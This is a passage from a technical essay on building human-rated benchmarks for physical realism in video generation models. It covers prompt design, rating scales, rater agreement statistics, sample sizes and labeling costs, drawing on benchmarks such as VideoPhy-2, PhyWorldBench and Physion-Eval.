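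The hard subset consists of 60 actions (1,200 prompts) on which CogVideoX-5B had a joint score of zero. Each action had only three test clips, so a zero is weak evidence that the action is hard. A generator that passed a quarter of its clips on every action would fail all three clips on about 42% of actions (0.75³), or 83 of the 197. CogVideoX-5B passed a quarter overall, so some of the 60 may be there by chance. But other generators also scored lower on the subset. Wan2.1-14B fell from 32.6% to 21.9% and Hunyuan-13B from 17.2% to 6.2%. Their scores weren't used to choose the subset, so many of these actions must be harder in general.

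The 2025 preprint gives the best result on the hard subset as 22%, which is Wan2.1-14B's 21.9% rounded. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, Bansal, Peng and colleagues give the best as 47.7%, which comes from a newer generator. Papernotes' *VideoPhy-2*, a machine-written summary of the conference paper, lists Wan2.2-27B-A14B at 47.7% on the hard subset and 55.4% overall, with Wan2.1-14B still at 21.9%. The summary is not fully reliable, since it swaps the numbers for sports and object actions, but its 47.7% matches the abstract. The team's conference slides still list Wan2.1-14B as the best generator, probably because they were based on the earlier results.

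One new model in the Wan series more than doubled the best score on a subset that the team had built to be difficult. A hard subset defined by one generator's failures is likely to become outdated quickly.

### How many prompts, and how much they should fix

A prompt tests a physical law only if the generated clip shows the event the prompt describes. In PhyWorldBench, Pika 2.0 followed the prompt in 52.1% of its clips and Sora-Turbo in 38.4%. At Sora-Turbo's rate, seven prompts for a law would yield two or three usable clips, and getting 20 would take about 52 prompts.

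Rewording a scene adds less to a benchmark than writing a new one. Each PhyWorldBench topic has 21 prompts but only seven scenes, so a generator that can't draw a trampoline may fail three prompts for the same reason. Comparing wordings is still useful, and Gu and colleagues did so to show that describing visible consequences helps a little.

Elaborate scenes lower scores for reasons that may have little to do with the law being tested. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of prompts in which one version had an abrupt change, such as something breaking, and the other a gentler one. Twelve generators got the change right in 22.1% of the abrupt clips and 42.1% of the gentle ones. In another 20 pairs, the success rate was 11.7% for scenes with several interacting forces or collisions and 18.3% for simpler scenes. VideoPhy-2's prompts with several events are a demanding test, but one event per prompt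 is better for testing a single law because it is easier to tell why a clip failed.

Prompts should also call for motion that a rater can confirm. Gu and colleagues examined 50 failed clips from each generator and found that a still or almost still scene replaced the expected motion in 34% of them for Pika, 24% each for Sora and Kling, and 4% each for Open-Sora and LTX-Video. The better generators did this more often, so the problem may grow as generators improve. VideoPhy told raters to judge whether a still scene could exist in reality. Under that rule, a ball that rests on a table when it should be rolling passes on physics, and the missing motion affects only the adherence score.

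### First frames, and properties they cannot show

With an image-to-video model, the benchmark's builder can supply the opening picture. Every generator then starts with the same objects, sizes and camera position, and raters know what should be in the scene. However, this excludes generators that accept only text. A still picture also doesn't show how fast things are moving, so the prompt has to describe the motion. If the prompt and the picture conflict, the generator may follow the picture.

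Milkey and colleagues measured that last problem with PhysicsLENS. They took 80 opening frames from public recordings of robots and wrote an ordinary prompt for each. For 30 of the frames they also wrote a matched prompt that kept the task but specified a hidden property, one the picture does not reveal. Ten of these prompts concern the thickness of a liquid, including the tea as thick as molasses. Eight concern the surface a robot wipes, seven the stretchiness of an object and five the weight of something the robot pushes. The prompts leave out the expected outcome, so a generator has to infer that thick tea pours slowly.

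Four generators made 119 usable clips from these matched prompts. Raters scored plausibility and adherence to the stated property on separate four-point scales, where 3 or more counts as a pass. Besides the 34 of 47 plausible clips that ignored the property, the team reports 28 clips that followed it, of which 15 were implausible. The full breakdown follows by subtraction:

| | Followed the property | Ignored the property |
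|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Implausible | 15 | 57 |

Only 13 clips, or 11%, were right on both counts. For the tea prompt, all four generators produced a plausible pour that ignored the thickness. In one of the opposite cases, the clip showed a table repelling liquid, as the prompt described, but a glass moved without anything touching it.

MAGI, whose robot often barely moved, produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that ignored the property. For the other three generators, 13 of the 26 plausible clips followed the property, compared with fewer than a quarter of the implausible ones. Plausibility scores alone would not have revealed that clips often ignored the property. Stating a hidden property lowered mean plausibility by 0.28 points on the four-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

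These results come from one clip per prompt, each rated once by a member of the research team. The rating form had no "insufficient evidence" option, so a low adherence score may mean either that the clip contradicts the property or that the robot never did anything to reveal it. The second explanation is likely for many of MAGI's clips. Benchmark builders who use hidden properties should add that option.

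Benchmark designers should also choose properties that call for visible motion, because a generator can get the right outcome by accident when the object is supposed to stay still. In one clip from Wan 2.2, a very heavy tape dispenser stayed where it was, as the prompt implied, and the clip got full marks for the property even though the robot's hand passed straight through the dispenser.

### Asking for impossible events

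PhyWorldBench has an Anti-Physics category of 105 prompts, in which things defy gravity, create energy, pass through each other, run backwards in time or multiply forever. In one, raindrops return to the clouds after hitting the ground. Models scored close to zero on these prompts. Pika passed 1.1% of them, compared with 31.2% of the prompts on fundamental physics.

Gu and colleagues conclude that generators copy their training data without understanding physics. The scores don't establish this, for the same reason as in T2VPhysBench's counterfactual test. One Anti-Physics prompt asks for a glass cup to pass through a solid table, and the team lists Hunyuan's clip as a failure because the cup rests on the table, where a perfect simulator of real physics would also leave it.

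Prompts that ask for physically impossible events need their own score. PhyWorldBench includes these prompts, its Anti-Physics category, in its overall average. A generator therefore loses points on a benchmark of physical realism when it shows rain staying on the ground, as real rain does. Without Anti-Physics, Pika's average would be about 29%, not 26.2%.

Prompts that describe impossible outcomes can still be useful as a check on ordinary prompts. Suppose one prompt states the correct outcome and another describes the same scene with an impossible outcome. If both clips show the correct outcome, the generator probably relied on what such scenes usually look like rather than on the stated outcome.

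### A prompt for conservation of momentum

Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* ties each question to a law, a set of objects, a time span and observable evidence. These four items also make a good checklist for writing prompts.

The pool shot is an awkward choice of scene, because a rater has to measure two speeds after contact and the white ball may be spinning. Two carts that lock together are easier to judge. If a cart of mass m moving at speed v hits an identical cart at rest and they join, then mv = 2m × v′, so the pair moves off at v′ = v/2. Only one speed matters after contact, and the answer doesn't depend on how bouncy the carts are. A prompt for this scene might read:

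> The video is one continuous real-time shot, taken from the side with a fixed camera. Two identical steel carts are on a straight, level, nearly frictionless track. The right-hand cart stands still in the middle. The left-hand cart glides towards it at a slow, steady speed, and the two latch together after about two seconds. The whole track stays in view for four more seconds.

The word "identical" makes the equal masses visible, which a figure in kilograms would not. The fixed side view keeps speed on the screen proportional to speed along the track. The time span is long enough to measure the motion before and after contact. The prompt includes the latch because it is part of the setup, but omits the pair's speed after contact because that is the outcome.

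A cart's own length can serve as the ruler. Suppose the clip has 24 frames per second and the first cart takes 12 frames to travel one cart length. The joined pair should then take about 24. If the rater is off by one frame in each count, the ratio could fall anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.3, so the form should accept that range. The rater answers four questions in order:

1. Does the left-hand cart reach the other one, and do they end up joined? If not, mark the law "not tested".
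2. Does the camera stay still, and can you see at least one cart length of travel before and after contact? If not, mark "cannot tell".
3. Does the right-hand cart stay still until the other touches it? If not, mark "violated".
4. Does the pair take about twice as many frames per cart length as the first cart did? If so, mark "followed", and otherwise "violated".

Other faults, such as a cart that changes shape, belong in a separate plausibility score.

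"Two carts collide on a track" is a bad prompt for testing conservation of momentum. PhyWorldBench has a similar prompt, "Two billiard balls collide", for which Open-Sora generated a clip of the balls sinking into each other. Raters can catch that error, but they can't check momentum because the prompt doesn't specify the masses. Any clip in which the first cart slows and the other moves forward is consistent with momentum conservation for some ratio of masses. The prompt also leaves the camera and timing open, so the camera might follow the carts, or the collision might come in the last half-second.

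Another bad version states the outcome, as some T2VPhysBench prompts do: "A cart hits an identical cart at rest, and they stick together and move off at half the speed, obeying conservation of momentum." Raters are likely to pass any pair that visibly slows down, even one that leaves at 70% of the original speed and so has 40% too much momentum.

The good version can also test a hidden property if the opening frame stays the same and the prompt adds that the right-hand cart is full of lead and weighs three times as much as the other. The pair should then leave at a quarter of the original speed and take about 48 frames to travel one cart length. If they take 24 frames with both prompts, the stated mass has not affected the motion, even though each clip looks plausible on its own.

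## Choosing raters and a scale, and measuring agreement

Raters using the cart form count frames. Most benchmarks use a quicker method, usually a judgment of the whole clip after one or two viewings. The format of that judgment limits what the benchmark can report. The choice of raters matters as much, because two people often score the same clip differently, and a benchmark's builder needs to know how often.

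### Five ways to score the same clip

In the earlier 60% pool clip, the red ball leaves too slowly. A rater might respond as follows under each kind of scale.

| Form of the score | Possible answer for the 60% clip | Work for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Plausible" | One viewing, one click |
| Graded level | 4 out of 5 | One viewing, one choice |
| Verdict on a named rule | "Momentum: violated", but only if the rater compares the speeds | One answer per rule, plus the measuring |
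| Full ranking | Third of ten clips | Watching all ten and keeping them in mind |
| Written fault with a time | "1.8 s: red ball leaves too slowly" | Slow playback, a category, a sentence, often a second reader |

VideoPhy and PhyWorldBench ask yes-or-no questions, so their results are pass rates, which are easy to interpret. A rate of 30% means that three clips in ten passed. But a ball that vanishes and a ball that rolls slightly too far each count as one failure. VideoPhy asks only about everyday physics because, as Bansal and colleagues explain, exact equations are harder to assess.

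PhyWorldBench passes a clip on physics only if it shows every listed consequence, so rater mistakes compound. A rater who judges each consequence correctly 90% of the time would pass a flawless clip with three consequences only 73% of the time (0.9³).

VideoPhy-2 moved to five levels, from "very unlikely" through "neutral" to "very likely", for both semantic adherence and physics. On the physics scale, the lowest level means numerous violations of fundamental laws and the highest means none, so raters must decide how to score a clip with one severe fault and no others. "Neutral" is also ambiguous, because a rater might choose it for a moderate fault or because the decisive moment wasn't visible. Raters can answer "cannot be determined" about individual rules, but not on the overall physics scale.

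Bansal and colleagues chose ratings over rankings because a ranking shows which of two clips is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. VideoPhy-2 has 102,000 human annotations on 6,800 clips, or 15 per clip. This is consistent with three raters each giving an adherence score, a physics score and a verdict on each of three rules.

The raters for VideoPhy-2 were 12 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test and earned $18 an hour. The team gave them detailed instructions and went through example annotations with them. In VideoPhy, raters had judged prompt adherence and physics in a single task with the prompt in view. VideoPhy-2 separates the two so that knowing what the clip was supposed to show doesn't affect a rater's physics score. For adherence, raters saw the short original prompt even when the generator had received a longer, machine-expanded version,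 which keeps the comparison fair between generators that accept long prompts and those that don't.

Raters who can't see the prompt can't check hidden properties such as the thickness of the tea. A benchmark that includes these properties needs a separate question about them, asked after the plausibility score, with the prompt on the screen.

### Ranking ten clips with no ties

Ranking removes disagreement caused by differences in strictness, since a strict rater and a lenient one may give the same clips different grades but still put them in the same order.

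The largest ranking study here is in *PhysInOne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces two million simulated videos for training generators. To test whether further training on these videos improved the physics of three existing generators, the team recruited 34 people to rank 801 generated clips in groups, from best to worst, with no ties allowed. Before ranking each group, the rater watched a reference clip from the simulator, which showed the correct motion. The team hid the generators' names and shuffled the clips.

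Raters judged clips on six criteria. A clip should match the reference in the path and timing of its motion, follow the physics implied by the prompt, and move smoothly. Objects should keep their shape, keep their identity, and not appear or vanish. Raters placed clips with other severe violations, such as reversed gravity, at the bottom unless the prompt called for those violations.

Zhou and colleagues converted the ranks to scores and averaged them. The averages for the ten versions they tested (three original generators and seven retrained ones) add up to 44.99, as expected if the worst clip in each group of ten scores 0 and the best scores 9, since the numbers from 0 to 9 add up to 45. The total is therefore fixed, however good or bad the clips are. One retrained version of Wan 2.2 averaged 5.95, compared with 2.26 for the original. Stable Video Diffusion, an older generator, went from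 6.09 to 6.08 under the same kind of training. The training may have done nothing for it, or it may have improved only as much as its competitors did. Ranks can't distinguish these cases, or show whether the best clip in a group obeys physics at all.

Banning ties also forces raters to choose between equally bad clips, which adds noise. And the ranks are hard to extend, because raters would have to compare an eleventh generator's clips with the old ones.

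The reference clip shows raters what correct motion looks like, which must help with unfamiliar scenes. But because one criterion is how well a video matches the reference's path and timing, the score partly measures resemblance. If the prompt doesn't specify a ball's speed, a video with a slower ball than the reference can obey every physical law and still score lower than one that copies the reference more closely.

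### What untrained viewers notice

A person scrolling past a clip and an engineer stepping through it frame by frame will catch different faults, though researchers often treat human judgement as uniform. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) studied both kinds of rater.

The team started from 2,486 real clips. Of these, 1,734 are third-person clips covering 17 phenomena in mechanics, heat and light. The other 752 are first-person clips filmed with head-mounted cameras by people working in kitchens. Five generators received the first frame and a caption of each real clip and produced 12,718 clips in total.

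For the first study, the team recruited 16 untrained viewers with no connection to the project. The researchers chose generated clips with clear physical faults and mixed them with an equal number of real clips. They trimmed every clip to between four and eight seconds and cut the first 20 frames, so that length and odd openings would not reveal which ones were generated. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. Viewers judged whether each clip looked physically realistic and were told to say yes unless it had a clear fault. The viewers made over 12,000 judgements.

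Zhang and colleagues score the viewers with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = (share of real clips judged realistic) − (share of generated clips judged realistic).

If viewers accept 90 of 100 real clips and 50 of 100 generated ones, J is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. J is 0 for viewers who can't tell real clips from generated ones and 1 for viewers who never make a mistake. A viewer who rejects every clip would catch every fault but also score 0, because J is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

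J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person clips, depending on the generator, and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person clips. The team concludes that untrained people reliably detect physical faults, which seems generous for the third-person clips. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, the share of correct answers is (1 + J)/2, which is 62% to 69% for third-person clips and 74% to 81% for first-person ones. Guessing would give 50%. If viewers accepted 90% of the real third-person clips, they also accepted 53% to 65% of the generated ones, all of which the researchers had chosen for their clear faults.

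J also doesn't measure how often a generator fails, because every generated clip in the test was faulty. A low J means the generator's faults are hard to spot. Kling 2.5 had the lowest J in both views.

Viewers did best where something visibly moved wrongly or changed shape. In third-person clips, they were more sensitive to faults in rigid motion and soft objects than in optics and heat. In kitchen clips, they did better on cutting, breaking and mixing than on liquids, friction and heating. J was also higher in scenes that changed faster. This may be partly because generators make worse mistakes in fast scenes, so the faults are easier to see even if viewers are no more perceptive.

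### Ninety trained raters and a reviewer

The second study used 90 raters with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and undergraduate training in physics. Each completed six training sessions, during which the team checked how well the raters agreed with one another and with reference annotations. The best 38 became senior raters.

Two raters annotated each clip independently, and a senior rater then read both sets of notes and settled the differences. Raters could play clips in slow motion, and for each fault they recorded a time to a tenth of a second, a category, a severity from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. In one clip, a block of ice sprays water for no visible reason and later grows as it melts, and the raters logged these as two faults with separate times. In another, a press flattens some basketballs, which then shatter instead of springing back.

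Zhang and colleagues found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips.

| Generator | Third-person: clips with a fault | Faults per clip | Severity | First-person: clips with a fault | Faults per clip | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 1.15 | 2.69 | 96.4% | 1.42 | 3.05 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 1.32 | 3.01 | 97.5% | 1.69 | 3.37 |
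| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 1.21 | 2.88 | 96.6% | 1.23 | 2.81 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 1.42 | 3.61 | 92.0% | 1.92 | 3.86 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 1.32 | 3.33 | 83.5% | 1.56 | 3.49 |
| All five | 83.3% | 1.28 | 3.10 | 93.5% | 1.56 | 3.32 |

Kling had the fewest faulty third-person clips, and Wan 2.2, the only open model of the five, had the fewest faulty first-person ones. The team suggests that commercial developers favour cinematic polish, which helps less with footage from a head-mounted camera. However, the number of first-person clips ranged from 402 for Veo to 763 for Sora, so the generators were not all tested on the same scenes.

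The averages in the severity column probably aren't all calculated the same way. The guidelines give a clip without faults a severity of 0, and the third-person averages seem to include those zeros. Wan's first-person average can't include them. With 16.5% of clips at zero and a mean of 3.49, the standard deviation would have to be at least 1.55, but the paper reports 0.75. Hailuo's first-person figure has the same problem. So Wan's 3.49 is probably an average over faulty clips only, while Kling's 2.69 includes the clean ones.

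The 83.3% is a rate of visible faults of all kinds, so the rate at which clips break mechanical laws must be lower. In third-person clips, the most common categories were implausible materials and what the team calls temporal coherence breakdown, in which an object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly from one frame to the next, as when the pattern on a tablecloth flickers. Many benchmarks would class that as a problem of picture quality. Builders who use written faults can keep the two kinds of fault apart by reporting the categories separately.

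The trained raters scored only generated clips, so there is no measure of how often they report faults that aren't there. The viewers' study measured this by including real clips. The trained raters would presumably find a few faults in real footage too, because they had spent six sessions learning to find them and worked with slow playback and a form that prompted them to report faults. Adding some real clips without telling the raters would have measured this rate with little extra work.

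This kind of annotation takes a lot of work. Three people handle every clip, and the clip counts in the results imply 10,990 annotated clips, or about 33,000 passes, many of them in slow motion. Unlike grades, the annotations let a developer look up what went wrong and when.

Ordinary viewers can replace trained raters for some purposes. They are better at judging whether an audience will notice something wrong with an advertisement, because they are the audience. They can also help screen clips for obvious faults, such as objects that vanish. They are a poor choice for optics and heat, and for any law that requires comparing speeds or times. We don't know how much better the trained raters would do on the same task, because the two groups judged different clips under different instructions.

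### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to measure inter-rater agreement is to count how often two raters give the same answer. This can mislead when one answer is very common. Suppose two raters each mark 93.5% of clips as faulty, the rate for the kitchen clips, but do so at random. They would agree on 0.935² + 0.065², or about 88% of clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. These two raters would have a kappa of zero.

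Graded scores need a statistic that recognises that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. The usual one is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between clips. For a single rater,

ICC = C / (C + R + E),

where C is the variance between clips, R is the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and E is whatever is left, such as lapses of attention.

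Suppose one rater gives three clips 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 3 and 2. They never give a clip the same score, so their exact agreement is 0%. They put the clips in the same order with the same gaps, so their correlation is 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) here is the variance between clips divided by the total variance. The clips' average scores are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 1. The raters' averages are 4 and 3, which have a variance of 0.5. There is no other variance, so the ICC is 1/1.5, or 0.67. All three numbers are correct, so a paper that reports "agreement" has to say which measure it used.

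Averaging several raters shrinks the noise. With k raters, R + E becomes (R + E)/k, and the ICC of the average is

ICC(k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where r is the ICC of one rater. This is the Spearman–Brown formula.

For PVBench, Chen and colleagues had ten people score clips from three generators, with five prompts for each of 25 physical dimensions. That makes 375 clips and 3,750 labels. The team wrote guidelines and examples for every dimension and trained the raters before they began. They report an ICC of 0.89, which is high, but it describes the average of all ten raters. The formula can be run backwards to find the value for one:

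r = 0.89 / (10 − 9 × 0.89) = 0.89 / 1.99 ≈ 0.45.

The average of three raters' scores would then have an ICC of 3 × 0.45 / (1 + 2 × 0.45), or about 0.71, and reaching 0.80 would take five raters.

So when one trained rater scores one clip, a little more than half of the variation in the scores is noise. Many benchmarks use three raters, as T2VPhysBench did. Even if those raters were as good as these ten and made independent mistakes, nearly 30% of the variation in their averaged clip scores would be noise. The ICC also depends on the clips. A set that mixes excellent and terrible clips will produce a high value even with careless raters, because the differences are obvious, while a set of ten similar clips from ten good generators will produce a low one.

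A generator's overall score can be much more dependable than the score of any one clip, since raters' lapses of attention average out over hundreds of clips. Differences in strictness between raters don't average out. If one group scores Kling and a stricter group scores Veo, the ranking of the two generators can reverse, so the same people should score every generator.

### Raters who put the same clips in different orders

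The agreement among PVBench's raters covers properties from shape and depth to momentum. Raters agree less when clips test specific laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) has 40 tasks, each a controlled scene with a definite physical outcome. In one, a ball launched at 45 degrees should reach a height equal to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. In another, two pendulums of equal length but different mass should swing in sync.

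Ten people rated 320 clips, eight for each task, on a five-point scale from a clear violation to no obvious violation. They could also answer that there was insufficient evidence, an option that VideoPhy-2's overall scale lacks. The team then compared the clips within each task in pairs, giving 40 × 28 = 1,120 pairs, and dropped 203 because at least one rater could not assess one of the clips. For 519 of the remaining 917 pairs (56.6%), different raters' scores put the clips in the same order or both tied them.

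Two people choosing among the five levels at random would match on about 36% of pairs, so the raters' agreement was well above chance. They still disagreed on more than 40% of pairs after the team removed the clips that raters found impossible to judge.

Gao and colleagues also showed raters 160 pairs of clips and asked which clip in each pair was better. Raters could choose either clip, a tie or insufficient evidence. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 58.5% of the time. That figure counts "insufficient evidence" as a failure to agree, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 56.6%, but side-by-side comparison evidently did not produce a consensus.

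The 56.6% is roughly compatible with PVBench's 0.89, though it looks much worse. Most of the contrast arises because the 0.89 is for an average of ten people, while the 56.6% is for individuals. If scores follow a bell curve and one rater has an ICC of 0.45, two raters will put a random pair of clips in the same order about 65% of the time, or slightly more if some of their disagreement is only a difference in strictness. Requiring ties to match as well lowers this figure.

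### Whether human judgement can serve as the standard

Researchers call human judgement the gold standard for these benchmarks, and it is hard to think of a better one for gross faults that anyone can see, such as a ball passing through a table. The case for human judgement is weaker when a law predicts a number, for two reasons.

Raters can misjudge a clip because they can't see the error or because they don't know the physics. Judging whether a ball's peak height is a quarter or a third of its range requires a ruler, and few raters will have used one. One task shows ice floating in water with a stone frozen inside. When the ice melts, the water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while it floats and only its own volume after it sinks. A rater who doesn't know this may well mark down a correct clip.

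Adding raters reduces only some of these errors. Random errors of perception cancel out, which is why ten people are more dependable than one, but errors that people share remain. If most raters expect the water level to stay the same, or expect a rolling white ball to stop dead when it hits the red one, the average of a hundred raters will be very consistent but still wrong. An ICC can't detect this, because it measures only whether raters agree with each other.

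The usual remedies are to train the raters, show them a reference clip and let them play the clip slowly. These could plausibly fix much of the problem, but the evidence is thin. Training can supply the missing knowledge about the ice, and slow playback helps with events that last a few frames. Chen and colleagues trained their raters on every dimension, yet the implied figure for a single rater is still only 0.45. Zhang and colleagues used both training and slow playback, but their results don't include how often the two independent raters agreed before the reviewer stepped in. Zhou and colleagues used reference clips but give no agreement figure in their account of the rankings. Gao and colleagues describe no training in their account of the human study, so their 56.6% may be lower than careful preparation would achieve. None of the four had trained and untrained raters score the same clips,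 which would show how much training helps.

A more promising remedy is to change what raters do. With the cart form, they count frames instead of judging momentum by feel, so two people who step through the same clip should usually get counts close enough to reach the same verdict. However, the form takes several minutes per clip and works for only one scene.

A builder who prefers quick overall ratings can still test how sensitive they are to physical errors. A simulator can render the cart collision with the pair leaving at half the original speed, and at 55%, 60%, 70% and so on up to 100%. Mixing these clips in with the ordinary ones shows how large an error has to be before most raters object. If they start to object only at 80%, the benchmark's human scores can't support claims about smaller violations of momentum conservation, however closely the raters agree.

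## How many human labels a benchmark needs

The number of labels in a human-scored benchmark is a product:

labels = generators × laws × prompts per law × samples per prompt × raters × prompt variants.

*T2VPhysBench* describes ten generators tested on twelve laws, with seven prompts per law, one clip per prompt from each generator, and three raters per clip. That makes 10 × 12 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 labels. Doubling both the generators and the laws raises the total to 20 × 24 × 7 × 3 = 10,080. Keeping the original generators and laws but running each prompt in four versions instead of one (plain, with the law named, with the law explained, and with an impossible outcome) also takes 10,080 labels.

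Physion-Eval is larger still, although it covers only five generators. Three expert viewings for each of the 12,718 clips Zhang and colleagues generated would total about 38,000 viewings, or about 33,000 for only the clips they annotated. Each viewing also takes more work than a T2VPhysBench label.

### What seven clips can show, and what 84 can

Suppose a generator obeys a law in half of its clips, and raters mark seven clips pass or fail. The usual 95% interval around a pass rate p from n clips is ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 7, that is ±0.37. The formula is rough for so few clips, but an exact calculation also shows wide variation. The generator will pass two or fewer of the seven clips, or five or more, 45% of the time. Adding raters doesn't change this, because three raters would produce 21 labels for the same seven clips.

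Comparing two generators takes more clips than measuring one. On T2VPhysBench, Wan 2.1 averaged 0.42 and Kling 0.35. Treat these as pass rates for now. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the customary 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of clips needed from each generator is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

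For scores of 0.42 and 0.35, this gives 7.85 × 0.471 / 0.0049, or roughly 760 clips per generator. With 84 prompts, T2VPhysBench can detect only gaps of about 0.21 or more, which is nearly the full difference between its best generator (0.42) and its worst (0.19). If each average rests on 36 scores, as the printed numbers suggest, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.31.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other benchmarks, as if all of them used pass-fail scores.

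| Clips per generator | Where | 95% interval at a pass rate of 0.5 | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | T2VPhysBench, one law | ±0.37 | 0.60 |
| 84 | T2VPhysBench, all laws | ±0.11 | 0.21 |
| 250 | PhyGround | ±0.06 | 0.12 |
| 590 | VideoPhy-2 | ±0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1,050 | PhyWorldBench | ±0.03 | 0.06 |

Detecting a gap half as large between two models takes about four times as many clips. Sora's place in VideoPhy-2 is very uncertain because its 23.3% score comes from 60 clips. The interval around that score runs from about 13% to 34%, which includes the score of every other generator on the list except VideoCrafter2.

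Human evaluations of generated text have also often been too small to reliably detect small differences between systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviewed 97 human evaluation experiments from a 2019 language-processing conference and found only one paper that had used a power analysis to choose its sample size. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), the median human evaluation of generated text covers 100 items. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that 100 items gave a statistical power of around 0.20 to detect a small gap between two summarising systems, and 500 items gave around 0.50.

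A small study that finds no difference has therefore not shown that two generators are equal. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) makes this point about generative models in general. Milkey and colleagues, for example, used matched prompts and measured a 0.28-point drop in plausibility over 29 scenes, with a p-value of 0.085, above the customary 0.05 threshold. If the true drop is 0.28, the test would have needed about 77 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

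### The assumptions behind 760

Some of the assumptions in that calculation are optimistic. It covers one comparison, but ten generators make 45 pairs, and keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 45 to 5% takes about 1,600 clips per generator. It also assumes the raters' verdicts are correct. If raters misjudge 10% of passing clips and 10% of failing clips, true rates of 0.42 and 0.35 become measured rates of 0.436 and 0.38, and even a single comparison needs about 1,200 clips per generator.

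The calculation also treats every clip as independent. If a generator tends to pass or fail all three wordings of a PhyWorldBench scene together, the detectable gap is closer to 0.11 than to 0.06.

Two features of T2VPhysBench reduce the number of clips needed. One is its graded scale, since scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 usually vary less than pass-fail scores with the same average. Suppose a generator earns those four scores on 25%, 30%, 25% and 20% of its clips. The average is 0.40 and the variance is 0.12, compared with 0.24 for pass-fail scores that average 0.40. The number of clips needed is proportional to the variance, so it falls from 760 to about 390.

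Giving every generator the same prompts also reduces the number of labels needed. A prompt that is hard for one generator is often hard for another, and prompts that both pass or both fail don't favour either. If the results were unrelated, generators with pass rates of 0.42 and 0.35 would differ on about 48% of prompts. If they differ on only 30%, with the better one alone passing 18.5% and the other alone passing 11.5%, about 470 shared prompts are enough to detect the difference in pass rates.

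With both reductions, a benchmark might need around 250 prompts, still three times as many as T2VPhysBench has. The exact number depends on how closely the generators' results agree, which a builder can estimate from a pilot with a few dozen prompts.

### More raters or more clips

Adding clips makes a generator's average score more precise than adding raters does. Based on Chen and colleagues' agreement figures, about 55% of the variance in one trained rater's scores is noise. Averaging three raters cuts the noise variance to a third, so the total variance falls from 1 to 0.45 + 0.55/3 = 0.63.

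On those figures, 84 clips with three raters give as precise an estimate of a generator's average as 133 clips with one rater, but they take 252 labels instead of 133. With ten raters, the 84 clips would match 166 single-rater clips and take 840 labels. No number of raters could make them match more than 187. These comparisons assume that the same people score every generator.

### One clip per prompt

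A generator starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed, and a different seed can turn a correct collision into a wrong one. Most of these benchmarks make one clip per prompt, so they can't distinguish a prompt that a generator always fails from one it fails half the time. Milkey and colleagues acknowledge this about their own clips and interpret their matched pairs only in aggregate. Chen and colleagues fix the seed, which makes a run repeatable but still gives one clip per prompt.

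Suppose a generator passes half of a law's prompts with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Its true pass rate is 0.5. Seven prompts with one sample each give the familiar ±0.37. A builder who can afford three times as many clips has two choices:

- Three samples from each of the seven prompts narrow the interval to ±0.28.
- One sample from each of 21 prompts narrows it to ±0.21.

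New prompts are better than repeated samples of the same prompt for estimating a pass rate, but repeated samples are needed for any claim about a particular prompt, including the claim that a hidden property changed the motion.

Several products in T2VPhysBench, including Kling and Pika, can return four videos for one prompt, which makes it tempting to score only the best one. If half of a generator's clips pass, at least one in a set of four will pass 94% of the time. A benchmark should set its rule for choosing clips in advance, for example by always scoring the first.

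### Hours and money

VideoPhy-2 is unusual in publishing what its labels cost. Bansal and colleagues paid $2,600 to have three raters label each of about 3,400 benchmark clips. That is 76 cents a clip, or 25 cents for each rater to give two scores and three verdicts on rules. At the raters' wage of $18 an hour, 25 cents pays for about 51 seconds. The labels for training the automated judge cost another $3,515 for 3,350 clips, or about 70 seconds by the same calculation. These times are upper limits if the totals include the platform's fees.

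Careful rating takes longer. For *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark of generated driving videos, ten annotators scored clips shown beside depth maps and object outlines. Each annotation took 2 minutes 8 seconds on average, and the whole job took more than 930 hours.

The table below estimates the cost of several designs at 51 and 128 seconds per label, with three raters paid $18 an hour. Each design has ten generators except the one in the second row, which has twenty.

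| Design | Clips | Labels | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2VPhysBench as stated | 840 | 2,520 | 36–90 | $640–$1,610 |
| Twice the generators and laws | 3,360 | 10,080 | 143–358 | $2,570–$6,450 |
| 760 clips per generator, one overall score | 7,600 | 22,800 | 323–811 | $5,810–$14,590 |
| 760 clips per generator for each of 12 laws | 91,200 | 273,600 | 3,880–9,730 | $69,800–$175,100 |

The stated design is cheap, and a small laboratory could afford even the doubled version, but supporting claims about individual laws costs much more. A benchmark that ranks generators overall can pool its prompts across laws, but one that compares them on momentum needs enough clips on momentum alone. Even detecting a gap as large as 0.21 on each law takes 84 prompts per law, or 30,240 labels, twelve times the stated design.

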